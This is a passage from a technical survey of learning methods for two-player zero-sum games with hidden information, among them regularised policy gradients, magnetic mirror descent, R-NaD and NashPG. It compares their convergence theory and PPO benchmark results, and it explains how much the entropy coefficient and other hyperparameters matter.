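$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-16h^2}}{h}\approx 8h.$$

This threshold is 0.08 at $h=0.01$, 0.40 at $h=0.05$ and 0.83 at $h=0.1$. At $h=0.25$ and above, no pull makes the players converge. If the players take turns, there is no outward drift to overcome, and any positive pull makes them converge when the steps are small.

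An entropy bonus with coefficient $c$ has the same effect near the centre. The entropy of a coin choice is about $\log 2-2x^2$ there, so the bonus pulls with strength $4c$, and at $h=0.05$ the players would need a coefficient of about 0.1. (The step size here applies directly to the probabilities, so these thresholds don't translate into learning rates for a neural network.)

The pull also makes it worthwhile to reduce noise. Without it, players who estimate their gradients from batches of $B$ rounds drift away from the equilibrium however large the batches are. With it, they hover at a typical squared distance of about

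$$\frac{8h}{B\,[\,2a-h(a^2+16)\,]}.$$

For $h=0.05$, $a=0.5$ and batches of 100 rounds, the typical distance is 0.15. Increasing the batch size to 10,000 rounds reduces it to 0.015. Cutting the step size to 0.01 instead, with batches still at 100 rounds, reduces it to 0.03.

### A pull that moves the solution

Regularisation towards an even mix doesn't move the equilibrium of matching pennies, which is already an even mix. It does move the equilibrium of the biased rock-paper-scissors of Hennes and colleagues, where rock beats scissors for three units. Suppose we subtract from each player's payoff $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their policy from uniform play. A player then does best by choosing each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{u(b)/\alpha}$, where $u(b)$ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent. When both players do this, neither can improve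 their penalised payoff, and economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Solving the equations for several values of $\alpha$ gives the following.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 59.6% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 25.0% | 58.4% | 16.6% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 32.4% | 52.4% | 15.2% | 0.17 |
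| 1 | 38.6% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.67 |

At $\alpha=0.2$, the probability of scissors is further from a third than it was at equilibrium, because both players play rock more often and rock beats scissors. An opponent who knew this policy would always play paper and earn 0.08 a round.

No deviation from the regularised solution can gain more than $\alpha\log 3$, because the solution already has the highest possible penalised payoff and the penalty for playing a single action every time is $\alpha\log 3$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the solution less exploitable, but it also requires smaller steps.

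### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned this kind of pull into a general algorithm, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The "magnet" is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, with $q_t(b)$ for the current estimate of what action $b$ earns, the new policy maximises

$$\sum_b\pi(b)\,q_t(b)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

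The first penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and the second keeps it near the current policy $\pi_t$, with $\eta$ as the step size. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(b)\propto\Big[\pi_t(b)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(b)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With a uniform reference, this update adds $\eta q_t(b)$ to each action's score and then divides every score by $1+\alpha\eta$. Without the division, it would be multiplicative weights. The division gives older payoffs less weight. If the payoffs stopped changing, the scores would settle at $q/\alpha$, which gives exactly the quantal response policy.

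For two-player zero-sum games with one decision per player, Sokota and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium if

$$\eta\le\frac{\alpha}{L^2},$$

where $L$ measures how strongly a change in one player's strategy can affect the other's gradient. Each step then divides the bound on the divergence from that equilibrium by $1+\eta\alpha$. In matching pennies, if we measure distances in the ordinary way, $L$ is 4 and the condition becomes $a\ge16h$, about twice the pull that the players need. The stated rate is exact at that boundary. At $h=0.05$ and $a=0.8$, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1.04 every step.

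The condition also implies that weaker regularisation lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence. In biased rock-paper-scissors, where $L=3$, the largest permitted step at $\alpha=0.2$ is 0.022, and the guaranteed rate halves the divergence every 156 steps. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples this time, so at $\alpha=0.1$ it takes 624 steps.

In games with several decisions, the proof requires players' strategies to be written in sequence form. This assigns each action the product of the player's own probabilities along the path up to and including that action, which makes the expected payoff linear in each player's products. The proof doesn't cover policy-gradient learning that adjusts the probabilities at each information state separately. That version still converged in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and small versions of dark hex and liar's dice when Sokota and colleagues set the step size to a tenth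 of the regularisation strength.

They also tried to remove the bias in two ways, by weakening the pull over time and by letting the reference policy trail behind the learner. Both versions kept approaching the Nash equilibrium in the four games. They did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization or better, but CFR+, an improved variant of that algorithm, did best.

Their test with neural networks is less conclusive. They converted an existing PPO implementation to MMD by changing its penalty, and trained both on dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. Between one and ten million steps, MMD's approximate exploitability fell, while PPO's didn't reliably fall. But they tuned the regularisation strength and step size for MMD and left PPO at its default settings.

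### Resetting the reference policy

Instead of weakening the pull, a learner can keep it strong and move the reference policy. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, developed the method that became Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), best known for its use in the board game Stratego. They first showed that the recurrence theorem for "follow the regularised leader" also holds in sequential games with hidden information, provided there is an equilibrium that uses every action. Then they changed the game's rewards to stop the cycling:

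$$r_i^{\text{reg}}=r_i-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{\text{ref},-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

If a player's policy gives an action twice the probability that the reference policy does, taking that action lowers the player's reward by $\alpha\log2$ and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. In continuous time, the learners' distance from the regularised game's equilibrium falls at a rate of at least $\alpha$ times the divergence between that equilibrium and their current policies, so they can't keep circling it.

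The complete method works in rounds.

1. Take the uniform policy as the reference.
2. Train both players on the changed rewards until they settle.
3. Make the policies they settled on the new reference, and return to step 2.

Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the original game and $\pi_k$ the solution of round $k$. Summed over the two players, the divergences satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1}).$$

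Each round brings the players closer to equilibrium by at least the amount they move. They stop moving only when the reference is an equilibrium, at which point the penalty no longer distorts the outcome.

In biased rock-paper-scissors we can solve each round exactly. The table compares two strengths, with the divergence given per player.

| Round | Exploitability, $\alpha=0.2$ | Exploitability, $\alpha=1$ | Divergence from equilibrium, $\alpha=1$ |
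|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.212 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.206 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.145 | 0.023 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.231 | 0.016 |

A fixed uniform reference at $\alpha=0.2$ would leave exploitability at 0.084, but resetting it four times almost eliminates exploitability. With the stronger pull, the divergence falls slowly but in every round, as it must. Exploitability rises in the last two rounds because the solutions spiral around the equilibrium and some directions are easier to exploit than others. Someone who tracked only exploitability might conclude at round 5 that the method had failed.

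In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) train players inside a learned simulation of a game. They prefer R-NaD to MMD as the learning rule, partly because MMD with a fixed reference is guaranteed to converge only to the regularised equilibrium.

The harm a fixed reference does depends on how good the reference is. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that if the reference has exploitability $\epsilon$, the regularised solution's divergence from it, summed over the players, is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. If the reference is an equilibrium, as in matching pennies, the solution equals it. Their bound on the solution's own exploitability is much looser, at about 0.46 when $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.2$ and payoffs are at most 1.

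Their experiments also show a case where resets do harm. They took policies already close to equilibrium and trained them further in one part of the game, assuming that the opponent had made its earlier choices according to a fixed policy. The learner stayed near equilibrium when the reference policy was fixed, but when the reference was reset during training, the learner gradually became a best response to the assumed opponent and was easy to exploit in the full game. Resets remove the pull towards the starting policy, which helps only if the training game's equilibrium is the one being sought.

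### NashPG

The guarantee for resets assumes that the learners solve every round exactly. In a large game they can only train for a while and hope to be close. The neural-network version of R-NaD trains with NeuRD, the rule that leaves out the factor $\pi(a)$. Yu and colleagues suspected that this was why R-NaD had done worse than policy gradients in the benchmark of Rudolph and colleagues. Their method, NashPG, keeps the resets but uses an ordinary policy gradient within each round. For player $i$, the objective is

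$$\mathbb E[\text{payoff}]-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\pi_{\text{ref},i}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where the second average is over the information states $s$ that player $i$ visits. The program samples games between the current policies, updates both players with PPO's clipped objective plus the penalty, and repeats this $K$ times. Then it copies the current policies into the reference and starts the next round. In most of the experiments $K$ was 10,000 and there were 25 rounds. The code differs from independent PPO by about 20 lines.

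Yu and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised form, iterative MMD, which runs MMD to convergence in every round before resetting the reference. Its divergence from equilibrium falls strictly in every round until it reaches an equilibrium. NashPG departs from the conditions of this proof in three ways.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every complete plan some probability, at least when the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Even Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because a first player who has checked with the jack should never call a bet. The proof also applies the penalty to a player's distribution over complete plans, while NashPG applies it at each information state and weights the states by how often the current policies visit them, so the weights change as either player learns. Finally, NashPG stops each round after a fixed number of updates, whether or not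 the policies have settled. Yu and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee for NashPG.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation strength in Kuhn and Leduc poker. For NashPG, R-NaD and MMD alike, final exploitability fell to a minimum as strength increased, then rose again. Very weak regularisation could not control the noise. When regularisation was too strong, MMD settled on a solution far from equilibrium, whereas NashPG and R-NaD remained stable but had made too little progress when training ended. The slow column in the table above shows the same effect without any noise. A strength of 0.2 worked well for all three methods in both games, so they used it everywhere else.

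The main comparison covers seven games and adds two methods that use pools or averages of past policies. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains a network to imitate the average of past best responses, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version of double oracle that finds best responses by reinforcement learning. In four of the games, from Kuhn poker to abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, the researchers could compute exploitability exactly. NashPG roughly matched the other methods in Kuhn poker and matched or beat them in the remaining three games. NFSP and PSRO often converged more slowly.

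The remaining three games are too large to compute exact best responses, so Yu and colleagues trained PPO agents to exploit each policy, which gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. They also played NashPG against the other methods. The table shows NashPG's average payoff per game, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Game | Against MMD | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against R-NaD |
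|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.153 ± 0.046 | 0.163 ± 0.041 |
| No-limit hold'em, simplified | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.149 ± 0.015 | 0.104 ± 0.064 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.174 ± 0.017 | 0.092 ± 0.008 | 0.107 ± 0.008 |

NashPG clearly beat MMD only in poker. Part of that lead may come from using the same regularisation strength, 0.2, for both methods. MMD keeps any bias its fixed reference causes, so it might have done better with weaker regularisation. The evidence that resets help is therefore stronger in the games where the researchers measured exploitability exactly. Still, NashPG didn't diverge in any of the seven games, which is encouraging given how little of the theory applies to it.

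To test their suspicion about R-NaD, Yu and colleagues replaced NeuRD with PPO and kept the changed rewards and the resets. This sometimes made results worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker but improved them substantially in the larger games. In some cases R-NaD with PPO matched NashPG, so the resets weren't what held R-NaD back in large games. They credit PPO's better-developed stabilising techniques. Noise may also contribute, because NeuRD's sampled updates have higher variance and a larger game leaves less data for each information state.

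### Guarantees for policy gradients in sequential games

Other work tries to prove convergence for updates at each information state, like PPO's. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm QFR depends on the choice of penalty. Earlier theory weighted the penalty at each information state by the player's own probability of reaching it. With that weighting, a learner that samples games would have to correct for the opponent's influence on which states come up, which again means dividing by small probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead weight the penalty by the probability that both players and chance together lead to the state. Sampled games visit states with exactly this frequency, so the learner can add up the penalties along each game without a correction.

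With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the policies' divergences from the regularised equilibrium over $T$ sampled games add up to at most about $\sqrt T$, so their average is at most about $1/\sqrt T$. At least one policy must have a divergence no larger than this average, and its exploitability in the original game is roughly proportional to the regularisation strength. Finding this policy, however, requires computing exploitability regularly during training, which is impossible in the games where a policy gradient would be most useful.

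The requirement that players learn faster at later decisions is also demanding. The increase needed from one decision to the next depends on the game and grows as the pull weakens. If it were tenfold, players would learn 100,000 times as fast at the sixth decision in a row as at the first. In the experiments, QFR beat MMD in all four small games, which Liu and colleagues credit to its optimistic steps. In liar's dice it lost narrowly to a method based on average policies, with an exploitability of 0.174 against 0.167.

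*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) extended the guarantee to the last iterate. A player's payoff contains products of probabilities from successive decisions, so following the gradient might lead to a poor local optimum. Rewriting the policy in sequence form removes these products and makes the payoff linear. The two descriptions correspond one to one as long as the player reaches every information state with some minimum probability. Under that condition, a player who could gain a lot by switching to a best response must also have a large gradient, so a learner can't get stuck at a bad policy. Adding the penalty of Liu and colleagues strengthens this property enough to prove convergence.

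To guarantee that players reach every state, Kalogiannis and Farina have each player, with a small probability in each game, pick one of their own information states at random and play the actions that lead toward it before returning to their policy. The players take turns updating, and one learns faster than the other. Under these conditions, the last iterates of softmax policy gradient and of natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, both come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium on average over runs. The number of updates and sampled games is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game tree.

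This is the closest theoretical result to the policy gradients used in practice for imperfect-information games. It still assumes a separate set of parameters for every information state, and the game tree of no-limit hold'em is too large for a guarantee polynomial in its size to be useful. Its exploration rule also differs from anything in standard PPO. Exploitability fell throughout training in the experiments, but these covered only Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, two-by-two dark hex and liar's dice.

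### One slow learner and one fast learner

Unequal learning speeds can help even without a penalty. Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher takes steps of size $h_x$ and the opponent takes much larger steps of size $h_y$. Whenever the matcher favours one face, the opponent quickly moves to the other and stays there, which pushes the matcher back toward an even mix. In the limit of small steps, the matcher ends up swinging no further from even than

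$$\tfrac12\sqrt{h_x/h_y}.$$

If the opponent learns 100 times as fast as the matcher, the matcher stays within 0.05 of an even mix, so nobody can win more than 0.1 a round against it. The opponent keeps swinging between always playing heads and always playing tails.

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) proved a general result of this kind for two-player zero-sum Markov games. Both players see the state but not each other's actions, and each runs a basic policy gradient on their own rewards with some random exploration. One player learns faster than the other and so is always close to a best response, which means the slow player is effectively reducing their worst-case loss. After a number of games polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game, a policy picked at random from the slow player's training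 run is, on average, within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case result. The number of games needed also depends on how hard some states are to reach.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for the fast player, so getting good policies for both sides takes a second run with the roles reversed. The players must also agree in advance who will be slow, so they aren't fully independent. The learning rates are proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\epsilon^6$ for the fast one. For $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the fast player learns about 30,000 times as fast as the slow one, and both learn extremely slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise these exponents. They left open whether players with equal learning rates could reach equilibrium in the last iterate. Players using extragradient steps did so in their experiments, but the condition usually used to prove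 such convergence fails even in a game with a single state.

### Doing without regularisation

Regularisation adds settings that someone has to choose, namely the strength of the pull and either a schedule for weakening it or a rule for moving the reference. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, argue that this is especially awkward when the payoffs themselves change during training, because the learner is then chasing a solution that depends on the current game, the strength and an outdated reference all at once. They propose a rule from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics:

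$$\dot\pi(a)=[u(a)-\bar u]_+-\pi(a)\sum_b[u(b)-\bar u]_+.$$

The notation $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Every action that does better than average gains probability in proportion to its advantage, and all actions give up probability in proportion to their current probability. An action with zero probability can still gain some, so the rule avoids the delay that the factor $\pi(a)$ causes in softmax policy gradient.

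In matching pennies, when the opponent favours heads, the matcher's rule works out as

$$\dot x=y(1-2x)^2\approx y-4xy.$$

The first term produces the usual circling. The second pulls the players toward an even mix with strength $4|y|$, without requiring them to choose a reference. This pull weakens as they approach the equilibrium, and their distance from it falls roughly like $1/t$, whereas a pull of fixed strength makes the distance fall exponentially. With a fixed step size, the outward drift would exceed the pull very near the centre, so Zhang and Stella's proof requires step sizes that shrink over time.

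Noise is harder to deal with because, even if two actions are equally good, random errors will make one of them look better than average, and the rule counts only the positive errors. Zhang and Stella prove that the policies still settle near the equilibrium, within a region whose size depends on the noise. In matching pennies with 10,000 rounds per update, a player can be up to about 0.12 short of a best response under their bound. When the actions are about equally good and equally noisy, the extra terms from these errors push every action's probability toward the same value. The noise then acts like an entropy bonus and can likewise shift a biased equilibrium.

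The experiments use settings that suit BNN. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed continuously, BNN stayed close to the moving equilibrium, while regularised replicator dynamics, the basis of R-NaD, oscillated widely. A neural-network version of BNN also outperformed methods based on regularised replicator dynamics on a set of one-shot and sequential games. But in sequential games the method relies on counterfactual values, so a learner that has only sampled games to learn from may again have to divide by its own small probabilities of reaching a state.

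## What hyperparameter tuning changes

Regularisation works only if its strength suits the size of the learning steps. In matching pennies we can calculate the right balance. For a neural network in a large game, researchers have to find it by trying different hyperparameters, which are numbers set before training, such as the learning rate, clipping range and entropy coefficient. If they choose badly, a sound method can perform poorly. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this explains much of PPO's poor record in games with hidden information.

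### The policy-gradient hypothesis

Their argument starts from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), in which each update raises the expected payoff, pulls the policy toward a reference policy and limits how far it moves. PPO and its relative, phasic policy gradient (PPG), do the same through advantage estimates, an entropy bonus and clipping. Yet MMD had done well in these games, and PPO had appeared in papers mainly as a weak baseline. Either the remaining differences between the methods matter a great deal, or researchers had run PPO with unsuitable settings.

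Rudolph and colleagues give several reasons to suspect that earlier experiments used poor hyperparameters. Researchers who expected PPO to fail had little reason to tune it carefully. Many compared methods by playing them against each other, which makes tuning harder when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. MMD also did well with much more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-agent tasks, so researchers who started from the usual values might never have tried enough.

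They therefore propose the policy-gradient hypothesis. It holds that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, well-tuned methods like PPO and MMD do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization.

Researchers had already reassessed PPO in a similar way for cooperative games. Most of them preferred off-policy methods, which store old experience and train on it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes. Yu, Velu and colleagues suggested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022) that people avoided PPO because they thought it wasted data and because tuning habits from single-agent tasks often carry over badly. They searched equally many hyperparameter settings for PPO and the off-policy method QMix. An earlier test on battles from the video game StarCraft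 had found independent PPO worse than QMix overall. In the new test, PPO's median win rate matched or beat QMix's on 21 of 23 maps, without using more data.

These results come from cooperative games, which have a potential, so tuning had no cycles to overcome. Adding players still lowered scores in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Independent PPO's average score fell from 24.0 out of 25 with two players to 20.8 with five. When the value function could also see the player's own cards during training, the score fell only from 23.9 to 23.0.

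### Seven thousand training runs

To test their hypothesis, Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games: phantom tic-tac-toe, three-by-three dark hex, the abrupt versions of both, and liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. By their count, these games have between 6 and 27 million information states. They compared seven algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD were the ordinary policy-gradient methods. The others were R-NaD, NFSP (based on fictitious play), PSRO (based on double oracle) and ESCHER (based on counterfactual regret minimization).

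For each algorithm, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of settings by multiplying most of the default values by random powers of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran each combination three times in each game with different random seeds, each run lasting ten million steps, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game ten more times with new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The experiment used more than 345,000 hours of processor time, or about 49 hours per run.

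The second set of runs corrects for luck in the first. Suppose all 50 combinations have the same true average exploitability, 0.20, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.017. By chance, the lowest of 50 such averages will typically be about 0.16, and the best five will average about 0.17. Ten new runs of any of these five will average about 0.20. Without the new runs, a method with noisier results or more trials would look better than it is.

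Fan and Farina's experiments show how large this kind of noise can be. They varied three settings separately, so each series of experiments included the same default combination. With that combination, independent PPO's average exploitability in abrupt dark hex was 0.126, 0.123 and 0.138 in the three series. A reader might mistake gaps of this size for differences between methods.

### What the benchmark found

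The three ordinary policy gradients had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly in every game. PSRO did badly in phantom tic-tac-toe and both abrupt games. In ordinary dark hex, where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy, PSRO with some hyperparameter settings found an equilibrium with one seed but not with another.

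Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained policies against each other, with each side moving first in half the games. A win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$. The table shows PPO's average payoff against five of the other methods.

| Game | MMD | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
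| Phantom tic-tac-toe | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In liar's dice, which has no draws, 0.49 means that PPO won about 75% of its games. Sokota and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for MMD over PPO, but they had tuned MMD and left PPO at its defaults. When both were tuned similarly, the two algorithms nearly tied, which suggests that MMD's earlier advantage came from tuning.

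Two policies can nearly tie even when both are far from equilibrium. Fan and Farina report the exact exploitability of independent PPO in three of these games. At PPO's best regularisation strength, it was 0.110 in abrupt dark hex, 0.105 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.102 in liar's dice. These figures are better than the benchmark's, but Fan and Farina also used a different network and optimiser, and in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe they trained on at least twice as many games.

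Algorithms that store the whole policy as a table can still do far better in games of this size. Rudolph and colleagues ran several for 512 iterations, each covering the entire game. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization reached an exploitability of 0.0004, roughly 1/300 of the best figure for independent PPO, while fictitious play reached only 0.287. The hypothesis therefore concerns only methods that learn from sampled games, which remain practical when the game is too large to store.

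### How fair was the comparison?

Rudolph and colleagues expected the specialised methods to lose, and they invite readers to scrutinise how those methods were tuned. The most obvious advantage for policy gradients was the starting value of the entropy coefficient. They set it to 0.05, following earlier work on MMD, and tested random multiples of it from 0.006 to 0.4. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, and three of the seven possible values fell in that range. If they had started from 0.01, their software's usual default, only the largest of the seven would have.

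NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. ESCHER's defaults came from its developers' settings for phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger version of dark hex, but ESCHER still did badly.

Rudolph and colleagues ran an extra hyperparameter search for PSRO, which trains each new best response for a set number of games. The main search varied this number from 125 to 8,000, and the extra search from 2,500 to 160,000. Results got worse in all four board games. In abrupt dark hex, for example, the exploitability of the best tenth of combinations rose from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. This may be because training each response for longer leaves time for fewer responses within ten million steps.

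Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. They tuned only numerical settings, not choices such as the type of optimiser. The specialised methods may have better settings outside the ranges they searched. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms continue to improve after ten million steps, so a longer comparison could rank them differently.

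### The entropy coefficient matters most

To find out which settings mattered, Rudolph and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a run's exploitability from its settings, then measured how much its predictions depended on each one. The table ranks six of the eight settings they varied for PPO, where 1 is the most important.

| Setting | Liar's dice | Dark hex | Abrupt dark hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
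|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Clipping range | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Batch size | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Passes over each batch | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Weight of the value function's error | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The entropy coefficient ranked first in every game. The other rankings varied widely, partly because 50 combinations are too few to separate settings with small effects. For R-NaD, the strength of the pull toward its reference policy ranked first in four of the five games. For PPG and MMD, the learning rate outranked the entropy coefficient only in ordinary dark hex, which doesn't require mixing.

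Popular reinforcement-learning libraries set PPO's entropy coefficient $\alpha$, which controls the strength of its bonus for randomness, between 0 and 0.01. These values suit single-agent tasks, where randomness mostly helps exploration and eventually lowers reward. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, the bonus also has to stop the policies from circling the equilibrium. If one action is worth $\Delta$ less than the best action, a policy that has settled plays it $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ times as often as the best action. For $\Delta=0.05$, this ratio is 0.7% at $\alpha=0.01$ and 61% at $\alpha=0.1$. A weak bonus therefore lets small, temporary payoff differences push the policy almost entirely to one action.

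A strong bonus makes players keep choosing worse actions. With two actions, this lowers the average payoff by at most about $0.28\alpha$ per decision. That loss is small at $\alpha=0.1$ but can add up over a long game.

The coefficient isn't always the same as $\alpha$. Rudolph and colleagues' PPO divides the advantage estimates by their standard deviation before each update. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a coefficient of 0.1 has the same effect as $\alpha=0.05$ without the division. The division helps a coefficient carry over between games with different stakes, but it also makes the effective $\alpha$ change during training as the standard deviation changes.

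Fan and Farina's tests show how sensitive independent PPO is to individual settings. Each row of the table gives the exploitability when one setting is changed and the others stay at their shared values, which were a regularisation strength of 0.1, a clipping range of 0.02 and $\lambda=0.95$ in the advantage estimate.

| Setting | Value | Abrupt dark hex | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Liar's dice |
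|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| | 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.115 |
| | 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| Clipping range | 0.02 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| | 0.05 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| | 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| | 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.180 | 0.220 | 0.119 |
| | 0.9 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
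| | 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| | 1 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 |

Regularisation has the same U-shaped effect here that NashPG's developers found in small poker games. Moving from the best to the worst of the four strengths raises exploitability by 70% to 105%, much more than the differences among independent PPO, MMD and PPG when each uses its best strength. A researcher could therefore make any of these methods look best by tuning only that one.

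### Step size, batches and repeated passes

The learning rate and clipping range affect how far the policy moves before PPO collects new data. Large moves increase the outward drift around a mixed equilibrium and make the policy follow the noise in each batch. PPO's objective can reward doubling an action's probability in about four batches when the clipping range is 0.2, compared with about 35 when it is 0.02. The wider range raised independent PPO's exploitability by 23% to 70%. But the best range depends on the algorithm. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, PPG's exploitability was 0.126 with the narrow range and 0.108 with the wide one.

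Larger batches reduce the noise in each update but allow fewer updates in a run of fixed length. Rudolph and colleagues' default batch was 1,024 steps, which allows about 9,800 batches in a run of ten million steps. Their search ranged from batches of 128 steps, which make updates much noisier and allow about 78,000 batches per run, to batches of 8,192, which allow about 1,200. With large batches, the policy may get too few updates to settle, especially if the clipping range is also small.

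Repeated passes get more learning out of each batch. By default, PPO went over each batch four times, split into four minibatches, for a total of 16 gradient steps. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO's probability ratio corrects for how the learner's own choices change at each decision, but not for changes in which situations arise or in how the opponent plays. In self-play with a single network, the opponent's policy also changes with every gradient step. The advantage estimates therefore become more out of date with each additional pass.

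Researchers also differ in which settings they anneal. Rudolph and colleagues reduced PPO's learning rate over each run but kept the entropy coefficient constant, which leaves a permanent bias toward uniform play. Fan and Farina reduced both after the first 500 iterations. By iteration 2,000, the learning rate and clipping range had fallen to a quarter of their starting values, and the regularisation strength to half. This fits the theory, because in matching pennies the regularisation needed to stop the outward drift is proportional to the step size. Regularisation can therefore safely weaken if the step size shrinks faster.

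### Why tuning gets harder as games grow

Settings that work for one game may not suit another. The settings that Mali and Czibula chose for two players didn't work with more players, and in Savcı's matrix games, the strongest safe pull toward a running average shrank as players gained actions. Longer games also add settings to tune. Rudolph and colleagues didn't tune $\lambda$ or the discount factor because their games were short.

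There is also evidence that settings can transfer between games. In all three of Fan and Farina's exact tests, independent PPO did best at a regularisation strength of 0.05, and VRPO also had a single strength that was best in all three. Fan and Farina then used the same network design and most of the same settings for VRPO in Dou Dizhu and no-limit hold'em, changing only the batch size, the length of training and the annealing schedule. VRPO beat strong programs in Dou Dizhu, so the settings were good enough for that game, but nobody knows how much better other settings would have been. The same regularisation strength may also have a different effect in hold'em, because the payoffs are much larger than in the board games.

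Finding out would take a lot of computing time. Rudolph and colleagues' procedure uses 200 runs to tune one algorithm on one game. A VRPO run on abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe takes about 46 minutes, so 200 runs in sequence would take about six days. A run on hold'em takes about 63 hours on four graphics processors, so 200 in sequence would take almost a year and a half.

Shorter trial runs save time but can favour large steps, which often do better early on and then plateau in the way Beukman and colleagues studied.

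Even small games can require a lot of tuning when researchers don't know what range to search. Lanier and colleagues tried entropy coefficients from 0 to 32 in their versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. They searched separately for every variant of each game and every share of recorded starts. Each search took about four billion training steps across their two methods.

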